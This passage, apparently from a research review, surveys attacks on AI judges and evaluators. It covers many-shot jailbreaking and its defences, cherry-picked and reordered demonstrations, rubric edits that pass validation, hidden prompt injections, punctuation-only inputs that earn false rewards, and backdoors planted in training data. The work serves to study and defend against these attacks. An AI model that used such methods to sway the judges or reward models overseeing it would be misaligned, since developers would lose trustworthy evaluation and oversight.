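Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. Four times as many examples divide the loss by 4^0.5, which is 2.

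| Examples | Loss | Probability of the unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 2% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 64 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

The loss falls steadily, but a developer who tested the attack with only four examples would see it almost never work and might conclude that the model was safe. If the loss floor K were 1, the probability could never exceed 37%, however many examples the attacker added.

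Anil and colleagues found similar curves when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia and common-sense questions. They infer that jailbreaking probably uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), calls the attack a special case of in-context learning. The matching curves support this inference but don't prove it, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve. If the inference is right, a developer can't easily remove the vulnerability without making the model worse at learning from honest examples.

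Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a higher α. If α rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example above, four times as many examples would divide the loss by 2.8 instead of 2. The higher α in larger models is consistent with a shared mechanism, because larger models also tend to learn harmless tasks from fewer examples.

The examples had to be varied, but they did not have to be on the same subject as the final request. When the final request asked for help with deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mix of examples from every other category worked about as well as examples about deception.

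### Attempts to stop it

Ordinary safety training made the attack need more examples, but each additional example remained about as useful as before. In the formula, training raised C and left α almost unchanged. Anil and colleagues then trained models on attacks of up to ten examples that ended in a proper reply, and the result was the same. To bring the loss down to some level L, ignoring K, an attacker needs:

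n = (C / L)^(1/α)

When α is 0.5, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples. This may prevent the attack if that many examples don't fit in the model's context window, but otherwise it only delays the attack.

Changing the prompt worked better. In an attack with 205 examples, adding a written warning before and after the user's text cut the success rate on requests about deception from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals at the beginning only cut it to 54%. The team did not measure how much the warning reduced the model's usefulness.

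Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, later changed the trend by training Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, some containing attacks with up to 65 examples. On three of their four test sets, more examples no longer made the unwanted answer more likely. On the fourth, they estimated that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples, which would need an input four times longer than the model could read. They may have succeeded where the earlier training failed because their training data included longer attacks, although they also used a different model.

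Their second measure removed the hidden markers that show the model who is speaking, so an imaginary conversation no longer looked like a real one. Combining the two measures worked best. The trained model could still learn a simple rule about sequences of ones and zeros from examples, which suggests developers can suppress this attack without losing in-context learning altogether.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found that a single example of a refusal can be enough to counter a many-shot attack if it comes last. It cut the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 4.2% when placed after the harmful request, but only to 42.5% in the middle of the attacker's examples and 58.0% at the beginning. This could explain why refusals at the beginning did so little in the 2024 study. It also suggests that the last position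 in a demonstration set is more useful to an attacker than the others, as did GPT-3's bias towards the last label.

### Learning from examples or failing in long inputs

Chen and colleagues propose that the examples act like a temporary round of training. They tracked the hidden states for a fixed harmful request in two small models. As the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16, these states moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. They argue that the movement is approximately:

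change in hidden state ≈ −(η / N) × sum over examples of (∇Z × ∇L)

∇L is the direction in which training on an example would change the weights, ∇Z converts that into a change in the hidden state Z, and η is the step size. The P-TTT update has a similar form, but P-TTT actually changes some weights. The approximation explains why the hidden states move in a harmful direction, but it doesn't fully explain why more examples help. It divides the sum by N, so the average effect of 16 similar examples is no larger than the effect of one.

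In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer evidence against the idea that these attacks work because models learn from the examples. They filled the inputs of Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of harmful examples, safe examples or meaningless text, and then asked 50 clearly harmful questions. The length of the input mattered most, and its content made little difference. Safe examples worked as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. This suggests that safety training becomes less reliable in long inputs.

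This can't be the full explanation either. In the deception experiment, attacks with the same number of examples succeeded or failed depending on their subjects. Most of Kim and colleagues' prompts also began with an instruction that encouraged misbehaviour. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the input was close to its maximum length. The instruction may have pushed the models towards misbehaviour while the length weakened their resistance. Kim and colleagues also took their harmful examples from public datasets, and suggest that unfamiliar examples might have had more effect.

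The two explanations imply different risks for evaluators. If examples teach a pattern, an attacker has to get hostile examples into the set. If long inputs make models unreliable, a judge given hundreds of examples could drift from its rubric even when all of them are honest.

### Whether newer models remain susceptible

Many-shot jailbreaking still works on some newer models, but much less often on the larger commercial ones. Chen and colleagues found success rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 examples. When they increased the number of examples to 256, the rate for the small Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% to 39.5%. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 also rose, but only to 10.7% and 12.1%.

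*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested attacks on GPT-5.4. Plain examples of harmful answers failed every time, but a reworked attack with ten examples succeeded on 24% of a standard set of harmful requests. A model that resists the familiar form of an attack can evidently still be vulnerable to a variation on it.

Broader tests of jailbreaks show large differences between developers. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. In August 2026 its testers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests covered jailbreaks in general, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from resistance to many-shot attacks.

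### From generators to evaluators

The argument for applying these results to evaluators is strongest for poisoning. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a judge with almost the same formula that ICLAttack uses for a classifier. Developers already ask safety judges to do one of ICLAttack's tasks, deciding whether a post is offensive. A judge that chooses between two labels is a classifier, and there is no obvious reason why a trigger in its examples would fail.

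The choice of models is a better reason to doubt that these results apply to current judges. ICLAttack's successes were mostly against models from 2021 to 2023 that had little or no training in following instructions. A current judge has a written rubric and a stronger prior about the right answer. ICLPoison reduced GPT-4's accuracy far less than Llama2-7B's, but the comparison favors GPT-4 because the attacker had prepared the examples on Llama2-7B.

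Many-shot jailbreaking usually makes a model write a harmful answer, but it can also work on short answers, which are closer to the labels a judge returns. Some of the tests by Anil and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and with enough examples Claude 2.0 gave the unwanted answer almost every time. A one-word output is therefore no protection in itself. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that ICRM followed reversed preferences more often when it was given more demonstrations.

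A model that resists jailbreaks may still follow hostile demonstrations when it works as a judge. Safety training teaches a model to recognise and refuse harmful requests. If the supplement maker's examples teach a judge to accept drafts that praise the company's vitamins, nothing in the input looks like a harmful request. Ackerman and Panickssery also point out that models learn to treat the developer's instructions as authoritative and to trust the user's text less. A jailbreaker's examples usually arrive as user text, while a judge's demonstrations often sit among the developer's instructions. GPT-5.4's resistance to plain harmful examples is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave as a judge with poisoned ones.

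Another difference is that a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal, whereas an attack on a judge has to change its verdict on a case. Changing a safety verdict may be harder, since the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested mostly kept to their own standard when the definition changed. On questions of taste or house style, a judge is less likely to have a firm standard of its own, so a few examples may be enough.

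How relevant these results are to a judge depends on how many examples it reads. The many-shot attack on Claude 2.0 had no effect with five examples, which is MemAlign's default. The power law is relevant to evaluators that read dozens or hundreds of demonstrations, such as ICRM, which reads 64, or Song and colleagues' judge, which reads 128. For an ordinary few-shot judge, the poisoning experiments are a better guide, because ICLPoison used five examples and the attack on code-writing agents used eight.

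An attacker may also control only some of the examples, whereas in many-shot jailbreaking the attacker writes all of them. If 20 of a judge's 100 demonstrations are hostile, putting n = 20 into the power law would ignore the 80 honest ones that favour the right verdict. The poisoning studies give a rough idea of what partial control can achieve. ICLPoison's damage was about proportional to the attacker's share of the pool. ICLAttack exceeded 90% success on film reviews once more than four examples contained the trigger, which would be all of them if a judge had only five. A contributor who gets one bad example into a random selection has far less control than that, though retrieval by similarity, as in MemAlign, would make it easier to fill every place.

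## Cherry-picked examples and changes that pass validation

The attackers in the poisoning experiments edited examples or wrote new ones. Someone who can only choose among honest examples still has a lot of freedom. A pharmacy with a pool of 40 correctly labelled drafts can fill a four-example prompt in this many ways:

40! / (4! × 36!) = 91,390

If order counts, the number is 2,193,360. Requiring two accepts and two rejects in every set doesn't narrow the choice much. With 20 of each in the pool, 190 × 190 = 36,100 sets remain, ignoring order.

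### How honest examples can mislead

The simplest method is to skew the verdicts. Three accepts and one reject were enough to make the video judge lenient. An attacker who has to keep the verdicts balanced can leave out counterexamples instead. Suppose the supplement maker's brand appears in 5 of the 20 accepted drafts and 5 of the 20 rejected ones, so it is unrelated to the verdict. The attacker picks two accepted drafts that name the brand and two rejected drafts that don't. There are 10 × 105 = 1,050 such sets, and in each the brand predicts the verdict perfectly.

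A random balanced draw would produce the same pattern about 3% of the time, so a developer who noticed it could not infer much. With four accepts and four rejects, a random draw would produce it only 0.03% of the time, but the attacker could still choose from 6,825 such sets.

The cases can also be unlike the ones the model will face. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, distinguish whether an example is correct from whether it is useful:

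usefulness of an example = error rate without it − error rate with it

A correctly labelled example can make a model less accurate. In one experiment, models were given 32 film-review examples, some of which were replaced with edited versions such as "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled negative. Every label was right, but the edited examples all involved negation. When all 32 were of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", did much less harm.

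This would be a weak attack on a current model. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed, and even Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.9% when half its examples, in random positions, were edited. The researchers wrote the misleading cases themselves and used them to replace randomly chosen examples. A cherry-picker would have to find such cases in the pool, but could choose the worst of them.

### How much ordinary draws differ

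Random draws of honest examples give some idea of how much someone could gain by cherry-picking. The video experiment in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* ran the full NExT-QA test five times, each with a different single example drawn at random. Measured accuracy ranged from 53.06% to 71.20%, compared with 55.11% with no example. A researcher who used only the best draw would have reported a gain of 16.1 points. The average gain over the five draws was 5.9 points, which could have been chance.

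The 18-point spread overstates how sensitive the judge was. "Accuracy" here means the share of answers the judge accepted, and the video model that generated the answers saw the same examples as the judge. Examples with longer answers led the model to write longer answers, which suited NExT-QA. Part of the spread came from these different answers rather than a change in the judge's standard, and the experiment doesn't show how large that part was.

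The judge assessed the same 200 answers under every set of examples, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. On NExT-QA, the two balanced four-example sets gave almost the same acceptance rate, but the counts of false accepts and false rejects show that at least 13 verdicts differed. An attacker who wants particular drafts accepted could benefit from such changes even if the overall acceptance rate stayed the same.

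Scores varied less when prompts had four examples than when they had one. The four sets other than the accept-heavy one scored from 53.6% to 57.9% on the full test, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If scores follow a normal curve with that spread, the most lenient of 100 random sets would be about 5 points above average, and the most lenient of 91,390 would be 8 or 9 points above. Four sets are too few for a firm estimate, and the video model's answers again contributed to the variation.

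### Searching for the worst set

Researchers have searched for harmful sets and orders of honest examples, but not with a judge as the target. The survey of attacks on judges by Al Masoud and colleagues lists no such attack.

The closest match is a test on ordinary language tasks by Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*. They drew many random sets from a pool of 400 correctly labelled examples, measured a model's accuracy with each set, and calculated every example's influence:

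influence of x = average accuracy of sets that contain x − average accuracy of sets that don't

They then built prompts from the examples with the lowest influence, keeping the labels balanced. Compared with random examples, these lowered LLaMA-13B's accuracy by 11 to 14 points on three of nine tasks and by about 3 points or less on the other six. Cherry-picking can therefore do serious damage on some tasks even when the labels are balanced. The models date from 2023 or earlier.

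The method requires only the ability to run the model. Someone attacking the pharmacy's judge would measure how often it accepts drafts that name the brand, instead of measuring its accuracy. If the pool held 40 examples, 300 random sets of four would include each example about 30 times, the average that Nguyen and Wong aimed for. Testing each set on 50 drafts would take 15,000 verdicts, compared with more than 4.5 million for testing every possible set of four.

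Searches for helpful examples have become even more efficient, and an attacker could use the same methods to find harmful ones. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of model calls by 87% compared with earlier methods. *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis* (M.S., Van and Wu, 2024) ranked examples with a small local model and then used them with a larger external one. If harmful examples also transfer this way, an attacker could prepare a set without sending the judge thousands of suspicious requests.

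Ranking examples one at a time can also fail, because their effects depend on the rest of the set. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) selected examples that had performed well across different orders and got worse results than with random selection. A cherry-picker may therefore need to test complete sets.

Cherry-picked examples may not look unusual. Chang and Jia (2022) found in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* that their most helpful examples were neither especially diverse nor especially predictable to a language model. If harmful examples are equally ordinary, a developer would have to compare the set with the pool it came from to detect the selection.

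### Changing only the order

An attacker who cannot change which examples are in the set may still be able to rearrange them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, tried this on Llama-3-8B with two to six examples and two tasks, one a dialogue and the other a set of "why" questions. They scored each response by its word overlap with a reference answer and counted an attack as successful if:

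(average score over all orders − score with the attacker's order) / average score ≥ 0.5

Trying every order of the examples succeeded on more than 50% of cases in one task and 80% in the other. A small network trained to propose bad orders did almost as well. Adding examples generally raised the average score but could lower the worst score, because six examples can be arranged in 720 orders and two examples in only two.

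We can infer little from these rates about a judge with a fixed prompt. The attacker used the correct answer to pick a new order for each case, but someone who rearranges a stored demonstration set has to pick one order for all future cases. Word overlap can also halve because the model phrased a good answer differently, while an accept-or-reject verdict changes only if the judge's score crosses the threshold.

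*The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2024) provides evidence about order from a task much closer to judging, though without an attacker. Six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 graded 72 English essays, using 117 prompts with different scored examples. The GPT-3.5 models tended to give higher marks when the last of three examples had a high mark. Converted to the five-point marking scale, the results for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 imply a gap of about 0.4 points between prompts with the same mix of marks that end with a high mark and those that end with a low one. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap was about 0.06 points. Order alone might therefore have changed some borderline grades from the GPT-3.5 models but few from the GPT-4 models.

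The most damaging position for the edited examples also differs between models. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 24 of 32 examples, Llama-2-7B scored 77.6% with the edited ones at the end and 81.1% with them at the beginning, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.1% at the end and 83.4% at the beginning. An attacker would have to test different example orders on the target judge or a closely related model.

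### Rubric edits that pass validation

A developer might try to catch a bad demonstration set by testing the judge on cases with known answers before using it. The closest evidence on whether this works comes from *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which studied an attack on rubrics rather than demonstrations. It assumed an attacker who can edit the rubric but not the judge's weights, the questions or the candidate responses. The developer compares the judge's verdicts with human preferences on a benchmark, then uses the judge on a different kind of case, called the target domain, without checking it there. The attacker has labelled samples from both the benchmark and the target domain.

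The researchers call the result Rubric-Induced Preference Drift. It occurs when an edit meets two conditions:

target agreement after the edit < target agreement before − τ

benchmark agreement after the edit ≥ benchmark agreement before − ε

Agreement is the share of response pairs for which the judge picks the response people preferred. τ is the smallest drop that counts as drift, and ε is the small loss the developer's check allows.

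The search for a harmful rubric began with a dozen candidates and ran for four rounds. In each round, the judge, Qwen3-14B, applied every rubric to samples from both domains. The search dropped rubrics that fell more than five points below the original on the benchmark, then kept up to ten of the rest, choosing those with the lowest target agreement. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the remaining rubrics to correct a list of the judge's supposed mistakes. The benchmark cases on the list were real mistakes, but the target cases were ones the judge had got right, with the answers reversed. The team instructed DeepSeek-V3 to improve the rubric without telling it that any answers were false. Finally, the team chose the rubric with the lowest target agreement among those that matched or beat the original on a separate sample of benchmark cases.

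The table shows agreement on 1,000 new pairs per domain. The first two rows concern helpfulness and the last two harmlessness. For comparison, the team also ran the search with only the benchmark as its goal. In another comparison, the team had DeepSeek-V3 write variations on the rubric without seeing any results, then kept the most harmful one that passed the check.

| Benchmark and target | Benchmark: original, attacked | Target: original | Target: benchmark-only search | Target: worst variation | Target: attacked |
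|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, real-world questions | 72.8%, 73.2% | 61.9% | 60.4% | 57.2% | 52.4% |
| UltraFeedback, creative writing | 72.8%, 72.1% | 59.1% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 54.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB | 68.6%, 70.6% | 82.6% | 85.0% | 80.2% | 54.7% |
| Anthropic's hh-rlhf, PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4%, 69.1% | 69.8% | 65.1% | 67.7% | 62.7% |

The attack cut target agreement by up to 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness, while benchmark agreement rose in three of the four settings and fell by 0.7 points in the other. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so on the RMB pairs the judge lost most of its ability to pick the safer response but did not start to prefer the harmful one.

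Ordinary overfitting to the benchmark explains little of the damage, except in the last row, where the benchmark-only search accounts for 4.7 of the 7.1 points. The "worst variation" column is the closest to cherry-picking, because the attacker only chose among rubrics that nobody had designed to do harm. This selection lowered target agreement by 2.1 to 4.7 points.

Reading the rubric would not have exposed the attack. In blind comparisons, two language models and human reviewers tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. One edited rubric included a sensible-sounding instruction to favour direct answers and penalise context that the user hadn't requested. One harmlessness question was "Do you cheat when playing games?" People and the judge with the original rubric both preferred an answer that explained why cheating is unfair, but with the edited rubric the judge preferred a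 bare denial.

The rubrics also worked on judges that the search had not used. Ding and colleagues gave the rubrics they found with Qwen3-14B to Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3, and target agreement fell in all eight combinations, by 2.1 to 21.7 points. An attacker could therefore prepare an edit on an open model without access to the developer's judge. When they repeated the search with Gemma-3-12B as the judge, target agreement fell in all twelve combinations, though in one case by only 1.1 points.

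### From biased verdicts to a trained model

The damage can outlast the judge if its verdicts become training data. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 response pairs per domain with the original rubric and again with the edited one. They then trained models on each set of labels by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. For a prompt with preferred response w and rejected response l, DPO minimises:

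loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w) / π₀(w)) − ln(π(l) / π₀(l))])

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a response during training, π₀ is the probability it assigned before training, and β sets the strength of the comparison. Training makes w more likely relative to l. If a biased judge swaps w and l, the bracket changes sign, and the same step pushes the model towards the worse response.

DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts per domain. When the training and test prompts both came from the target domain, the model trained on the edited rubric's labels won 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. A win rate below 50% means its responses were worse. DeepSeek-V3 had also written the edited rubrics, so it was not an independent judge, but separate reward models also gave win rates of around 40%.

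Models trained only on benchmark pairs also got worse, although the judge's agreement with people on the benchmark had not fallen. They won 43.1% of comparisons on benchmark prompts for helpfulness and 33.7% for harmlessness. Two judges with the same agreement score can make different kinds of errors. If one judge's errors are scattered and the other's all favour short refusals, only the second will train a model to refuse too often. Adding benchmark pairs to the target pairs therefore did not reliably help, and the harmlessness model trained on both won only 23.9% of comparisons on benchmark prompts.

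### Attempts to undo the drift

Ding and colleagues tried three ways to limit the damage. They added two or four honest examples to the judge's prompt, took a majority vote among three judges that used the same edited rubric, and required rubrics to pass a check on an additional benchmark. The table shows how many points target agreement remained below that of Qwen3-14B using the original rubric.

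| Target | No defence | Honest examples (better of two or four) | Majority vote | Additional benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The honest examples showed the preferences that the original rubric was meant to produce, but none came from the target domain, which may be why they helped so little. They affected Gemma-3-27B more, but not always for the better. Four examples raised its agreement on RMB from 60.5% to 67.8%, while two examples, though not chosen to do harm, lowered its agreement on real-world questions from 58.3% to 51.2%.

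Voting failed on the harmlessness pairs because the judges shared a rubric and so tended to make the same mistakes. The additional benchmark helped in three settings but did not help on RMB, where the harmful rubric beat the original on both benchmarks.

### From rubrics to examples

The same search could run on demonstrations. Instead of rewriting a rubric, the attacker would swap examples in and out of C and look for the set C′ that solves this problem:

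minimise target agreement with C′, subject to benchmark agreement with C′ ≥ benchmark agreement with C

Validation works the same way whether the attacker changed a rubric or a demonstration set. The developer sees only the agreement score, which is imprecise when the test is small. If a judge agrees with people 70% of the time, its score on 50 cases has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so even a fairly large drop could look like chance variation.

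The two kinds of attack overlap in MemAlign because MemAlign can turn feedback on cases into written guidelines. Ding and colleagues' search includes a similar step, in which DeepSeek-V3 rewrites a rubric to fit cases with reversed answers. Using only this step and then choosing among the resulting rubrics lowered target agreement on RMB from 82.6% to 58.7%, most of the full attack's effect. A contributor who logged false verdicts on one subject might get a similar rule into a MemAlign judge. But this result concerns false verdicts, not cherry-picked examples, and the contributor, unlike the search, could not generate many sets of guidelines and keep the most harmful.

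An attacker limited to honest examples has fewer options than one who edits the rubric. The rubric editor can write any rule, such as "penalise extra context", and apply it to every case, while the cherry-picker can only suggest a rule that some honest verdicts already fit, and the judge may not infer it. Consistent with this, honest examples that conflicted with the rubric changed Qwen3-14B's target agreement by at most 2.6 points. Gemma-3-27B's shifts of about seven points suggest that some judges would be easier to influence.

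The biggest uncertainty is whether any of this applies to the latest judges. Ding and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B with its reasoning turned off. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 600 answers to difficult questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. The study varied the model, its reasoning effort and the prompt, from a bare instruction to detailed guidance with examples. All 60 combinations gave the same verdict on 429 of the answers, and average accuracy was 96.5%, though for most answers the researchers treated the judges' own consensus as the correct verdict.

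Detailed prompts hardly changed accuracy, but they cut the share of errors that were false accepts by 28.9 percentage points. Since the judges made about 21 errors each, that is roughly six verdicts out of 600. The prompts changed instructions and examples together, so the experiment can't show how much the examples contributed. An attacker who cherry-picks examples would probably have little influence over a strong judge that can check each candidate against a correct answer. The same models' toxicity ratings depended more on the prompt, and people also agreed less with one another about toxicity. The attacker would therefore probably have more influence where the standard is a matter of opinion.

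## Attacks through the scored text or the judge's weights

An attacker without access to the demonstrations can still write the text being scored or tamper with the judge's training data. Researchers have tested both attacks on working judges, so this evidence is more direct than most of the evidence about demonstrations. None of the attackers in these studies controlled the judge's demonstrations.

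### Instructions hidden in the candidate

In a prompt injection, the candidate contains text addressed to the judge, usually an instruction to give a good verdict. A fixed instruction now has little effect on the strongest judges. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) put a note to the evaluator in the worse of two responses. The note reversed 0.4% of correct verdicts by Claude Opus 5.5 and at most 2.3% of those by GPT-5.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5, but 77.3% of those by the small Qwen3.5-4B. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. The note reversed between 0% and 49% of their correct verdicts, so a developer would have to test each model.

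A fixed note is a weak test, because an attacker can revise the text until it works. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, measured how much revision adds on two judges with 3 billion parameters. Random text changed 1.2% to 1.5% of verdicts in the attacker's favour, plain instructions changed about 5%, and text that a program had optimised against the judge changed 31% to 32%. Success rates evidently depend heavily on the set-up, since an earlier optimised attack reached only 23% to 24% on these judges but, according to Al Masoud and colleagues, 89% to 99% in the original 2024 experiments.

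Revising an attack also helps against newer models. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems that decide whether to block a request. Direct instructions and self-justifying remarks got at most 6% of blocked requests past any of them, but an adaptive search succeeded on 11 of 50 requests against GPT-6 Astra. On phishing emails, which call for an overall judgment, forged verdicts attributed to other moderation systems got 19% to 29% of flagged emails past a decision model called Jev. The forgeries worked when they stated a verdict on the content, but not when they only claimed authority.

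People who read the same candidate may not see the attack. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of research papers, some of which contained instructions invisible to a human reader. The hidden text lifted 65% to 76% of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold for Gemini models and GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-5 family was much more resistant.

### Short inputs that earn false rewards

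AI judges sometimes approve responses that have almost no content. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a judge often sets the reward by comparing a response with a known answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted responses consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. Reward models trained for the paper to resist such inputs accepted almost none of them.

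The team had chosen its ten inputs by hand. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched for short inputs automatically, and the sets it found caused false acceptances more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The hand-picked set caused them 54% to 72% of the time. The six judges were open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

The search covered only text that a model could plausibly write during training, so this kind of failure doesn't require an attacker. A model in training could produce such a response by chance and be rewarded for repeating it.

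### Persuasion and style

A candidate can also influence a judge without giving it an instruction. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive remarks to wrong solutions to mathematics problems and asked 14 judges to mark them from 0 to 5. The effects were small. One of the largest was an 8% rise in GPT-3.5 Turbo's average mark on a set of 40 problems, from 3.88 to 4.19. Wrong solutions got generous marks even without the persuasive remarks.

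Claims that the judge had previously approved similar reasoning had the strongest effect. They raised the average mark in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and test. Appeals to pity raised it in only 7, fewer than the roughly 12 expected by chance. A claim about past verdicts is a weak imitation of a demonstration, so real demonstrations might have a larger effect, but Hwang and colleagues did not test them.

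Changing a text's style has a larger effect. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) altered features such as an answer's length and tone while keeping its meaning, and used a program that learned from 25 attempts which changes a judge rewarded. Scores rose by 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale. Part of the gain comes from making many attempts and keeping the best. When DeepSeek-R1 reviewed research papers, the average score rose from 5.67 to 7.63, but repeated ordinary rewriting raised it to 6.84, and randomly chosen style changes raised it to 7.31. Learning which changes this judge rewarded therefore added only about 0.3 of the 2 points.

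Those preferences differed between judges, so altered answers often did not score well with judges other than the one the program had learned from. However, nearly all the judges favoured longer answers and italics. Correcting the scores for simple features such as length and headings hardly reduced the gains.

Strong judges have such weaknesses too. When Subramanian added fake citations to the worse of two answers, every text-writing judge changed about 30% of its verdicts, including Claude Opus 5.5, which had almost entirely ignored the note to the evaluator. The figure is approximate because one of the three kinds of citation often also changed the answer's content.

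A candidate attack of this kind exploits a preference the judge already has, whereas someone who controlled the demonstrations could try to create one.

### What control of the context adds

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) compares an attacker who writes the submitted text with one who can alter the judge's prompt template. Both used the same four kinds of attack. An attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The table gives averages over five judges and four tasks.

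| Attack | Through the submitted text | Through the prompt template | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 42.3% | 58.7% | 16.4 |
| Instruction preceded by distracting words | 35.7% | 47.2% | 11.5 |
| Instruction blended into relevant text | 48.6% | 62.4% | 13.8 |
| Automatically optimised text | 53.2% | 68.5% | 15.3 |

The average difference is 14 points, slightly less than the 15 that Al Masoud and colleagues report. This figure is rough because elsewhere the paper gives the optimised attack's overall success rate as 58.6% when averaged over judges and 60.5% when averaged over tasks, although both averages should cover the same trials.

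The comparison fits Ackerman and Panickssery's point that models trust the developer's part of the prompt more. Demonstrations placed there might give an attacker a similar advantage, but the attacker in this experiment inserted commands, not examples, and the judges were older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

The 14 points also measure only the effect of the command's position, not what an attacker could do with access to the template. Someone who can edit a template can rewrite the grading criteria, as the attacker in the rubric experiments did, instead of inserting a command that the judge may ignore. Someone who controls all the demonstrations doesn't need commands either.

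Even harmless differences in the prompt can affect how easily a candidate deceives the judge. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a comparison of 15 attacks on 12 models in which the choice of prompt template changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. An attacker who controlled both the examples and a later candidate might therefore be able to use the examples to make the judge more likely to accept that candidate.

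*Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) tested an attack closer to a poisoned demonstration, one that places false verdicts in the judge's context. In some panels, each judge reads what another member concluded. The researchers had an outside model write a confident but false statement about the case and presented it as another member's independent opinion, which the judges readily accepted. The forged opinion was about the case under review, whereas a demonstration is about a different case.

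### Committees of judges

A developer can also have several judges vote. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks succeeded 15% to 27% of the time against committees of five models with different architectures, and 10% to 19% against committees of seven. The committees needed 60% agreement to reach a decision, or five votes out of seven. If the optimised attack fooled each judge independently 53.2% of the time, it would win at least five of the seven votes in 28% of cases, but the actual rate was 19.3%.

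The committee probably did better than that because text prepared for one judge often failed on another. Attacks the researchers developed on open models worked on proprietary ones at most 35% of the time. An attacker who tested the text on the whole committee might succeed more often.

Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much extra members can help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine carried only about as much information as two independent judges, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. A standard formula shows how correlation produces this result:

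effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges could never raise that total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

A shared demonstration set would make this problem worse, because poisoned examples would reach all seven judges at once. The committee would then help only to the extent that some judges resist them. Voting also helped little on harmlessness in the rubric experiments, where three judges shared one altered rubric.

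Giving judges separate demonstration sets would limit an intrusion to some of them. *RoPoLL* (2026) studied how to combine scores when part of a panel is corrupted. Under one kind of corruption, at a 30% rate, its committee of three smaller judges outperformed a single judge with 18 times as many parameters. The researchers corrupted scores rather than demonstrations, so the test shows what a robust voting rule can do after an attack has reached a few judges, but not how often poisoned demonstrations would reach them.

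### Triggers planted during training

An attacker can also change the judge's weights by poisoning its training data. *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who trains a chatbot to put a trigger in every answer and poisons a judge's training data so that the judge learns to reward the trigger. The attacker therefore needs influence over both models.

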